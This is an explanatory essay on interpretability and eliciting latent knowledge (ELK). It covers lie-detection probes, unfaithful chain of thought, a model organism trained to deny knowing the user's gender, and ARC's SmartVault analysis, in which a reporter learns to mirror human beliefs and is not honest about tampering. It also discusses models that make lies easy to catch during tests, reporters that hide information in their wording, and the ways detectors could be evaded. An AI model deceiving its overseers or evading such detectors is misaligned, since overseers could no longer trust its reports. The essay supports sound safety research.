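# Interpretability and Eliciting Latent Knowledge as Means of Honest Communication with AI Systems

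## What the optimistic scenario assumes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it computes an answer. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things people cannot check. Researchers in both fields worry that a capable system might compute that a piece of software contains a dangerous flaw and still output that the software is fine. Anyone who relies on such a system needs a way to learn what it has worked out without having to trust its output.

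*What success looks like*, a June 2022 forum post by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, sketches six routes to a good outcome from very powerful AI. In Scenario 1, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) proves much easier than expected. Models understand human values better as they improve, and they do not naturally develop strong tendencies to seek influence. People use two kinds of tools to prevent and fix problems. Interpretability tools let them understand, "on the most basic level", the parts of a large model that matter, and ELK tools let them "honestly communicate with AI systems".

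The authors labelled this scenario hypothetical, noted that it did not describe the findings of AI safety research, and thought it unlikely. Their case for it rested on analogies. Parents usually protect their children, elected governments often serve their citizens, and companies often serve their customers, in each case through a fairly simple mechanism. Perhaps alignment has a simple mechanism too, and people can find out why it fails when it fails. Hobbhahn and colleagues called the analogies weak and gave a reason that bears directly on the tools: a few market failures rarely do major harm, but one unaligned AI could be disastrous. A tool that is usually right would therefore not be enough. (One reader raised a different objection, that aligned systems might still serve bad people's aims.)

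They named "fast progress in technical solutions" as the catalyst for Scenario 1. Hobbhahn later worked on some of these solutions. By 2025 he was at Apollo Research, where he co-wrote a study of deception detection and signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which is about reading models' written reasoning.

### From text to activations and back

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out what happens next. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block overwrites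 what it receives; each adds its result to a running total, known as the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the vector entering layer l, aₗ is what the attention block adds, and fₗ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick a token. The process then repeats with that token added to the text.

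A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers often find that a property of the input or of the model's reasoning corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and they call such a property a feature. Because each layer adds to a shared total, researchers can look for a feature in that total after any layer. The user sees only the output tokens, which are chosen one at a time from the scores the model computes at the end.

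### When output and activations disagree

A model's output can differ from what the model represents without any deception. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on half the questions.

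The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the conclusion followed. They trained it on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the set, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (here, a valid conclusion) above a random negative one (an invalid conclusion). Guessing gives 0.5.

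AUROC measures only ranking. Turning scores into verdicts also requires a threshold, which can be badly wrong even when the ranking is good. Villuri and colleagues traced most of the model's failure to a bad threshold. The gap between its YES and NO logits ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but it favoured YES on every question. Shifting the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations, so most of the apparently hidden knowledge was in the output probabilities.

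The gap looks larger on factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They compared how well a probe and the output probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe did 40% better on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. Villuri and colleagues are sceptical of designs in which the model answers freely. In their tests of that kind, ten surface features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes, so a probe's success there may have nothing to do with the model's internals. The size of the gap is therefore disputed, and it probably varies a good deal with the task.

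Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences and reports a more worrying gap. In safety tests, the method produced signs that Claude models suspected they were being tested when their output didn't mention it. Anthropic warns that such readings can be wrong.

Two other measures describe a detector at a fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. A lie detector that catches 80 of 100 lies and clears 900 of 1,000 honest replies scores 85%. One that never flags anything would score 50%, although it would be right about 1,000 of those 1,100 replies. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags, so ten flags on 1,000 honest replies is a rate of 1%. If lies are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still flag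 more honest replies than lies. For example, if a million replies contain 1,000 lies, a detector that catches 80% of lies at a 1% false positive rate will flag 800 lies and 9,990 honest replies.

### Honesty, truth and lies

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines both ideas formally and gives the example of a system that mistakes a plane for a bird. If it outputs "It's a bird", it is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues favoured truthfulness as a public standard because people can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something, and because a system under pressure to be honest might come to believe convenient falsehoods. But ELK is about cases where nobody can check whether an answer is true, which a truthfulness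 standard requires.

Confusing honesty with accuracy also produces misleading test results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 models neutral factual questions several times to establish what each believed, meaning the answer it gave consistently when nothing pushed it to do otherwise. A second prompt then gave the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Accuracy measured whether the belief matched the facts, and honesty measured whether the statement matched the belief. Across 27 models, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the honesty figures will have changed since. The two measures should still be kept apart because a model can improve its score on factual questions just by learning more facts.

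Definitions of lying vary. Ren and colleagues require the speaker to intend that the listener accept the statement as true. Evans and colleagues drop the requirement of belief and define a lie as any falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts a definition common in lie-detection research, under which a lie is a false statement made by a model that believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Cooney and colleagues point out that this definition is demanding for experimenters, who must establish what the model believes. If developers train a model to output that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learnt a reflex with no belief behind it.

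Experimenters therefore need a working rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule works as long as somebody knows the right answer. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

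### Written reasoning and planted secrets

Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. This chain of thought is the easiest place to look for what a model knows, provided it is faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt influences the answer by bypassing that text, the reasoning is unfaithful, and it may look sensible even though it isn't how the model reached the answer.

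*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects examples of the shortcut. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their written reasoning. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, they argued for it in detail. In another experiment, the prompt contained an explicit hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted option and almost never acknowledged the hint. A plausible explanation that does not match what happened inside the model is called a confabulation.

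To test a lie detector, researchers need lies they already know about. They often get them from a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. Cooney and colleagues trained one to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms for the speaker. When asked outright whether it believed the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, and then it did. Without that reasoning, the denial would not have shown what the model believed. The researchers acknowledge that this approach is circular. Showing that a model holds a contrary belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies that some method can already expose.

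### Four conditions

For people to communicate honestly with AI systems in the way Scenario 1 describes, four conditions have to hold.

1. The model represents the fact in question. It may not. Villuri and colleagues also asked small models where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths the probe managed an AUROC of only 0.58 and the logits 0.54, both close to guessing. The model had apparently not worked out the answer, and no tool can extract an answer that was never computed.

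2. A tool can read it. Finding a signal is only part of this, since a probe may latch on to something that merely accompanies the truth in its training examples. Zhang and colleagues caution that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Researchers usually have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

3. The reading stays right where people cannot check it. Researchers build and score their tools on questions with known answers, but the tools are for other questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that when the ground truth is less accessible, it is unclear even how a well-calibrated detector of falsehoods should behave. A tool that had learnt to predict what people would believe could pass every test on questions people can answer.

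4. The reading stays right when training, or the model itself, pushes against it. Cooney and colleagues doubt that test teams, with limited compute and data, can match the pressures at work in training a frontier model. They also raise the possibility that a model which recognises a test will make its lies easy to catch there and save subtler ones for real use. They knew of no study that had examined this directly for lie detection.

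How strictly the conditions must hold depends on what the lie detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour rather than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims that people can base a safety argument on, such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Some of the repair work in Scenario 1 could require only the weak hope, since a detector might be useful there even if it sometimes failed on hard questions. Honest communication requires the strong hope, so a detector that works only on checkable questions, or only until training creates pressure to evade it, is not good enough.

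## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting honest answers from an AI when humans cannot check them, and introduced its standard example. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded earlier that year. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

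Knowledge is latent, in this sense, when it is hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams camera images and laser-scanner readings to a person. The person and the drone's AI receive the same data, but the person can't interpret the scanner readings, so the AI may have a much better estimate of the size and shape of nearby objects. Its developers can't reward it for correct answers about those objects, because they have nothing to check the answers against.

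### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and of machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it.

1. A neural network called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions.
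2. People watch predicted clips and judge how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many action sequences and selects one whose predicted footage should earn a good judgement.

Many of the action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the footage instead. But the footage can mislead them, because a plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks perfect, so the plan scores as well as one that protects the diamond. If faking the footage is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to find plans that fake it, even though nobody built the system to deceive.

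The owner could install more cameras, have them watch one another, or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues thought such precautions sensible but didn't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. A human inspector is effectively another sensor, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

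Their alternative was to ask the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To make that prediction, it would almost certainly have to represent, somewhere in its computation, that something will happen to the camera. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

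To get an answer, the developers add a reporter, which is a second output head (a set of extra layers). It turns the predictor's internal activations into answers, just as the original head turns them into footage. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see what happened. The developers train the reporter to match people's answers on those clips and hope it will also answer honestly about plans that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

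### What the two reporters compute

To see how the hope could fail, they assumed that the predictor and the people who label the clips both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for things that can take different values, such as where the diamond is. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net specifies how probable each value of a node is given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of some nodes and calculating probabilities for the others.

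The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs its probabilities for the later footage. Its other nodes could stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a diamond. A person has a different net. When labelling a clip, they fix the nodes for the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the rest, and read the answer from the nodes the question is about.

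The direct translator calculates the value of each node in the person's net from the values the predictor has inferred for its own nodes. For example, the person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and answers with whichever of the person's options covers its location.

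The human simulator takes the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor. It feeds them into a copy of the person's net, infers what the person would infer, and gives the answer the person would give. It ignores everything else the predictor has worked out.

Christiano had already written the two computations as formulas, slightly simplified here, in a post called *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω be the observations, in this case the footage, and let q be the question. A person who has seen the footage assigns probability P(s | ω) to a course of events s. The AI describes events in its own terms, s′, and assigns them probability P′(s′ | ω). The function c translates the AI's description into the person's.

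Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Only the direct translator's formula includes P′, the AI's beliefs about what happened. So for any given footage, the human simulator gives the same answer whatever the AI believes.

The human simulator and the direct translator can give very different answers. Suppose a person expects that in 10,000 attacks on the vault, the diamond will stay safe in 9,000 and thieves will take it in 1,000, faking the footage in ten of those thefts. The camera would then show a diamond in 9,010 cases, 9,000 of them real. A person who sees the diamond on camera should therefore be 99.9% confident that it is safe, and the human simulator will report this. But the predictor may have inferred that this sequence of actions puts a false image on the camera, and its own nodes may represent the pedestal as almost certainly empty.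 In that case, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone.

The two terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which describes a way to train language models under several levels of oversight quality, relies on the same distinction.

### A thousand clips

Suppose the developers train the reporter to answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" on 1,000 clips that a person can judge. They then use it on 100 clips in which a thief has taken the diamond but nobody could tell from the footage.

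| Clips | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judgeable clips, all labelled correctly | Matches 1,000 labels | Matches 1,000 labels |
| The same clips, with 10 mislabelled | Matches 990 labels | Matches 1,000 labels |
| 100 clips with undetectable tampering | Answers "No" 100 times, correctly | Answers "Yes" 100 times, wrongly |

When the labels are perfect, neither reporter makes any errors, so they score equally well. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The reporter it finds depends on other things, such as which one is simpler for the network to represent.

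When ten labels are wrong, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, so training would select the wrong reporter. This assumes that the labellers' mistakes were predictable, for instance because they missed the same visual clue each time, since the human simulator can copy only mistakes it can predict. Adding harder clips to the training set doesn't help either. If the developers added the 100 tampered clips, the labellers would mark every one "Yes", so the human simulator would match all 1,100 labels and the direct translator at most 1,000.

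Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to cope with bad labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour. The tolerable error rate depends on how quickly the reporter learns. If 10,000 examples are enough to train it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because it seemed more tractable than the tie, which remains even when every label is right.

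*ELK prize results*, ARC's post about a contest for solutions that it ran in early 2022, shows why the footage can't distinguish the two reporters. It compares two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator answers "Yes" to both, while the direct translator answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Someone who knew which situation was which could tell the reporters apart by these answers, but wouldn't need a reporter to find out whether the diamond was safe.

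### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world where the strategy might fail, and specifies how the predictor works and how people label the clips. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can ask for details and try to show that the breaker's account contradicts itself or that training would produce the good reporter. If the builder can't show either, the builder needs a new strategy.

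Any counterexample the breaker proposes is "fair game, no matter how improbable", according to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case, however the predictor works internally. Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, methods that depend on people not being outsmarted could stop working soon after AI systems become more capable than people, with little warning or time to find replacements. Second, working on the worst case may be easier in one respect, because researchers can test an idea against a simple imaginary example in much less time than it takes to build and train a real system.

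The researchers knew that their imaginary examples were unrealistic, because a real neural network doesn't carry out inference in one tidy Bayes net. They argued that it is clear what an honest reporter should do in the Bayes net case, so a strategy that fails there is unlikely to work in a messier network. They accepted that messiness could affect how large a network can get before a strategy fails. As a caricature, a strategy that worked for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work for real networks of up to a trillion, if most of a real network's parameters were doing something else.

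Christiano defended the approach more generally in *My research methodology*. He also expected a lot of experimental work to follow any solution on paper, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. In the ELK report, he estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible.

A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but the strategy may still work on the systems people actually build. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". In Scenario 1, where alignment is easy, the simple strategy of training on easy questions might work. Even then, a perfect score on the clips people can judge would not give them reason to believe it had worked, so they would need other evidence.

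### Which questions count

ARC restricted itself to what it calls the narrow version of ELK, which covers questions that people already understand and that have a clear right answer for anyone who knows what happened. The breaker wins a round by describing a case in which the model understands the question but gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The researchers had no formal definition of knowing, so they looked for cases where the model's knowledge was hard to dispute, especially those where the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened.

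The diamond is clearly gone if someone swaps it for a fake and runs off with the real one. But if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond, and ARC would not count either answer as a failure. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields and have no concept of a chair that persists from one minute to the next. It should still answer yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. But if an intruder has replaced the chair with a lookalike, answering that nothing has happened to it would be clearly wrong.

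Narrow ELK doesn't require the AI to explain ideas that people lack. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge him towards 7 when Alice asks for a random number between 1 and 10. People have no better explanation for his choice than chance, so ARC would accept "chance" as an answer. Now suppose that Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People would ordinarily explain this by saying that he learnt it at school. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produces the word for him, that answer is wrong. The AI has to reveal whether the ordinary explanation of what people see is true. ARC thought that reliable answers to such questions might be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but that claim needs separate examination.

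### Three attempts at better data

The human simulator matches the training labels because the labels record what people believe after watching the footage. A natural remedy is to find labels that record what really happened in clips that would mislead people. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to produce such labels.

One strategy is to have a trusted human operator run the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching, and then label the clip. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer will contradict the operator's label, while the direct translator will match it.

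The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which checks for all 100 flaws. The operator's trick fooled the observer, but a person could have understood it, so a thorough enough search through human ideas will find it. This reporter matches the operator's labels except where the predictor itself has missed the trick, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too. Later, the SmartVault's AI might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The improved simulator would find none of the 100 flaws and report that the diamond was safe.

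If the problem is that people know too little, AI assistants could help them learn more. Proposed ways to keep such assistants trustworthy include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants split a hard question into parts that are easier to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these methods work perfectly. Operators could then carry out and label far more sophisticated tampering, which would expose a reporter that simulates what people understand today.

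This counterexample arises because ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computing power than training the same AI without it. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to skip it. The predictor learns by gradient descent, while people and their assistants learn by doing something like science, and nothing guarantees that both methods acquire the same knowledge with the same computing power. The report compares a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model could well take far more computing power to train. A bad reporter could therefore simulate the best-informed people that the available computing power can produce and still miss tampering that depends on something only the predictor has learnt.

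This argument is weaker than the one about the 100 flaws. The researchers called it plausible and noted that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

If gradient descent is the better way to learn, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world, an idea called **imitative generalization**. For each possible change to the human Bayes net, a search procedure estimates how well a person, with AI help, would predict the footage after making that change. It selects the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. The person then uses the new net to operate the vault and label the clips. Since the search can use as much computing power as the predictor's training did, people should no longer be at a disadvantage.

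But the net that predicts footage best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Or those nodes might remain but stand for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. A person using the net could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room, so they could label only the footage.

Christiano had tested an earlier version of this story in *My research methodology*, in which an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. He concluded that this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He then revised the story to account for the fact that an AI must reason about some things at a higher level. The AI could still use concepts that are more basic than people's, or simply foreign to them, which would lead to the same difficulty.

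Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case. They spend the rest of their report on penalties based on how a reporter computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues have since proved an impossibility theorem about training that depends only on behaviour.

### Ontology mismatch

An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model uses and the concepts people ask about. Christiano and colleagues worked out one case in full using the Game of Life, a mathematical toy devised by John Conway in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

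Suppose some people live in this world and can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large block of the grid. They have inferred from the changing totals that the world contains several kinds of object. One kind, called D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. They also know of regions, called Active, that send out a D on 2% of steps, but they don't know why.

The predictor has learnt the rules for cells. It considers every possible history of the grid, discards those that don't fit the observed totals, and uses the rest to predict future totals. It has no node for D and no 2% rule. People use "D" for a particular pattern of five living cells that moves diagonally across the grid under these rules.

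Now suppose someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. The direct translator needs a definition of which pattern of cells counts as a D. It goes through the histories the predictor has not ruled out and adds up the probabilities of those in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator works out what people would infer from each history's block totals, without looking for the pattern itself, and reports the result. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same totals as a D, people would wrongly believe they were seeing a D, and the human simulator, unlike the direct translator, would report that belief.

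Anyone who knows about both cells and objects can write this translation down, but the people in the example know only about objects. If they examined the predictor's model, they would find rules about cells that forecast their observations extremely well, but no mention of a D. They could propose translations from cells to objects and test them on cases they were sure about, but the human simulator's translation would pass those tests too.

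Christiano and colleagues did not think this was hopeless. They compared it to receiving the program that simulates our universe, along with the software that turns it into video. The program's rules might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover, but working out which parts of it correspond to everyday things could be much quicker, and the right answer might be obvious once somebody found it. However, a worst-case solution would need a procedure for recognising the right answer in every case, and they could not describe one.

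They were also unsure how much mismatches between a model's concepts and people's concepts matter. They thought a clean difference in basic physics, like the one in the Game of Life, was a useful illustration but unlikely to occur. They worried more about messy differences, where a model reasons in ways that people would not recognise as concepts at all. They estimated that matching the two sets of concepts accounted for between 5% and 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty. They did not rule out that large language models mostly use the same concepts as people, which is roughly what the optimistic scenario needs. In the easiest case, a single neuron would represent whether the diamond is in the room, and researchers could read it. Even then, they would have to check that the neuron did not instead represent whether a person would think the diamond is there.

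## Can training alone produce an honest reporter?

When the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well on questions that people can answer. Developers could break the tie by adding a penalty to the training loss for some feature of how the reporter computes its answers, so that training selects the reporter with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues examined five penalties and found a counterexample to each, though some are more convincing than others.

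### Five penalties

The most obvious way to favor an honest reporter in training is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, including all of the person's concepts and how they relate. A direct translator only has to specify how those concepts are represented in the predictor, so it may need fewer parameters. Developers could increase this difference by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole model of the person's thinking.

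But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the person's model, which stays the same size. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, a fairly simple rule can identify the people. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer at each step and may eventually be longer than a description of how a person thinks. Christiano and colleagues granted that this example isn't realistic and that the growth can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they thought translation might already be complex for existing networks.

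A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The simulator has to carry out inference in the person's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look the answer up. A huge predictor again slows translation, since with ten trillion nodes almost any answer might involve consulting many of them. But the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow with the predictor. The counterexample therefore also has to assume that the training questions are fairly easy for a simulator. Adding very hard questions might not help. For example, nobody can feasibly recover an encrypted message without the key, so neither reporter could answer a question about its contents. Developers would need questions that are slow to answer by simulating a person but quick to answer by consulting the predictor. Christiano and colleagues could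 not rule out such a dataset, and they were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than any of the earlier ones.

Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the footage last. The human simulator needs the footage, while the translator needs only facts that the predictor computes earlier. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person will believe.

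A more careful thief defeats this penalty. He tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if he is sure that nobody could notice. Once he has tampered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain that he will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps during training, training may favour it. The reporter would then declare the diamond safe in exactly the cases where the tampering was perfect.

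Developers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce gibberish with most other predictors. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The proposed penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers.

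A modified simulator gets around this by storing a description of the predictor it was trained with and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. It works with only one predictor, so it gets the lowest possible penalty. A complexity penalty would count the parameters needed to store the description, but the description might be short. For example, a predictor that models low-level physics could have an enormous number of nodes that all follow the same few laws. Describing it would take few parameters, even though translating from so many nodes would take a lot of computation.

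The last penalty compares answers across inputs. Two plans might involve nearly the same actions and footage, with the tampering visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it would look suspicious. A simulator considers each input separately, so it might need far more computation than an honest reporter to keep its answers consistent across many randomly chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues replied, with an argument they called "very far from watertight", that a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. They suspected that such answers always exist, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. Finding them might also take little computation, because the checks depend mostly on how people reason and not on the size of the predictor.

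Most of these counterexamples require a predictor so large, or with concepts so unlike people's, that simulating a person is easier than translating. If capable models share most of people's concepts, a simple penalty might work. Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that the problem involved any fundamental difficulty, and Christiano put the chance of a major advance within a year at 25%.

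### What the prize contest produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest in early 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all of ARC's published counterexamples. The judges then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

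One winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes of answer. In an imagined series of robberies, the thief raises a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames of the video and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost identical answers. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth. Developers could look for such jumps between inputs that produce similar activations in the predictor. But similar activations may represent very different situations. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the list only slightly but can change its meaning greatly, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

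Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. If developers allowed only a few fixed answers, it could still encode information in its answers to questions about which people have no evidence, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

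A third winning approach was to train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. ARC noted that this resembles an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world, such as one that tracks objects and then begins to track cells as well. Adding a human simulator for the new way might be easier than adding another translator. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

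### The impossibility theorem

ARC and its entrants considered one proposal at a time, but Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to prove a result about a whole class of training strategies. These diagrams are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and the arrows into it show what information the agent has. A utility node stands for the objective the developers train the agent on.

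In one example, an agent checks computer code. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's verdict and E the verdict of a human engineer. The agent's reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from Y to the utility node, because the developers can base the reward only on the engineer's verdict. During training, all the engineer's verdicts are correct. Later, the agent receives code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

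Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the agent's own model of the world. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. To define honesty, let o be everything the agent observes, and let Pr_A be probability according to the agent's own model. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o)

Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. If its model gives "correct" a probability of 60%, "correct" is the honest answer, even if the code has a fault. The agent doesn't have to mention its doubts, because the researchers wanted the definition to cover plain assertions like those language models make.

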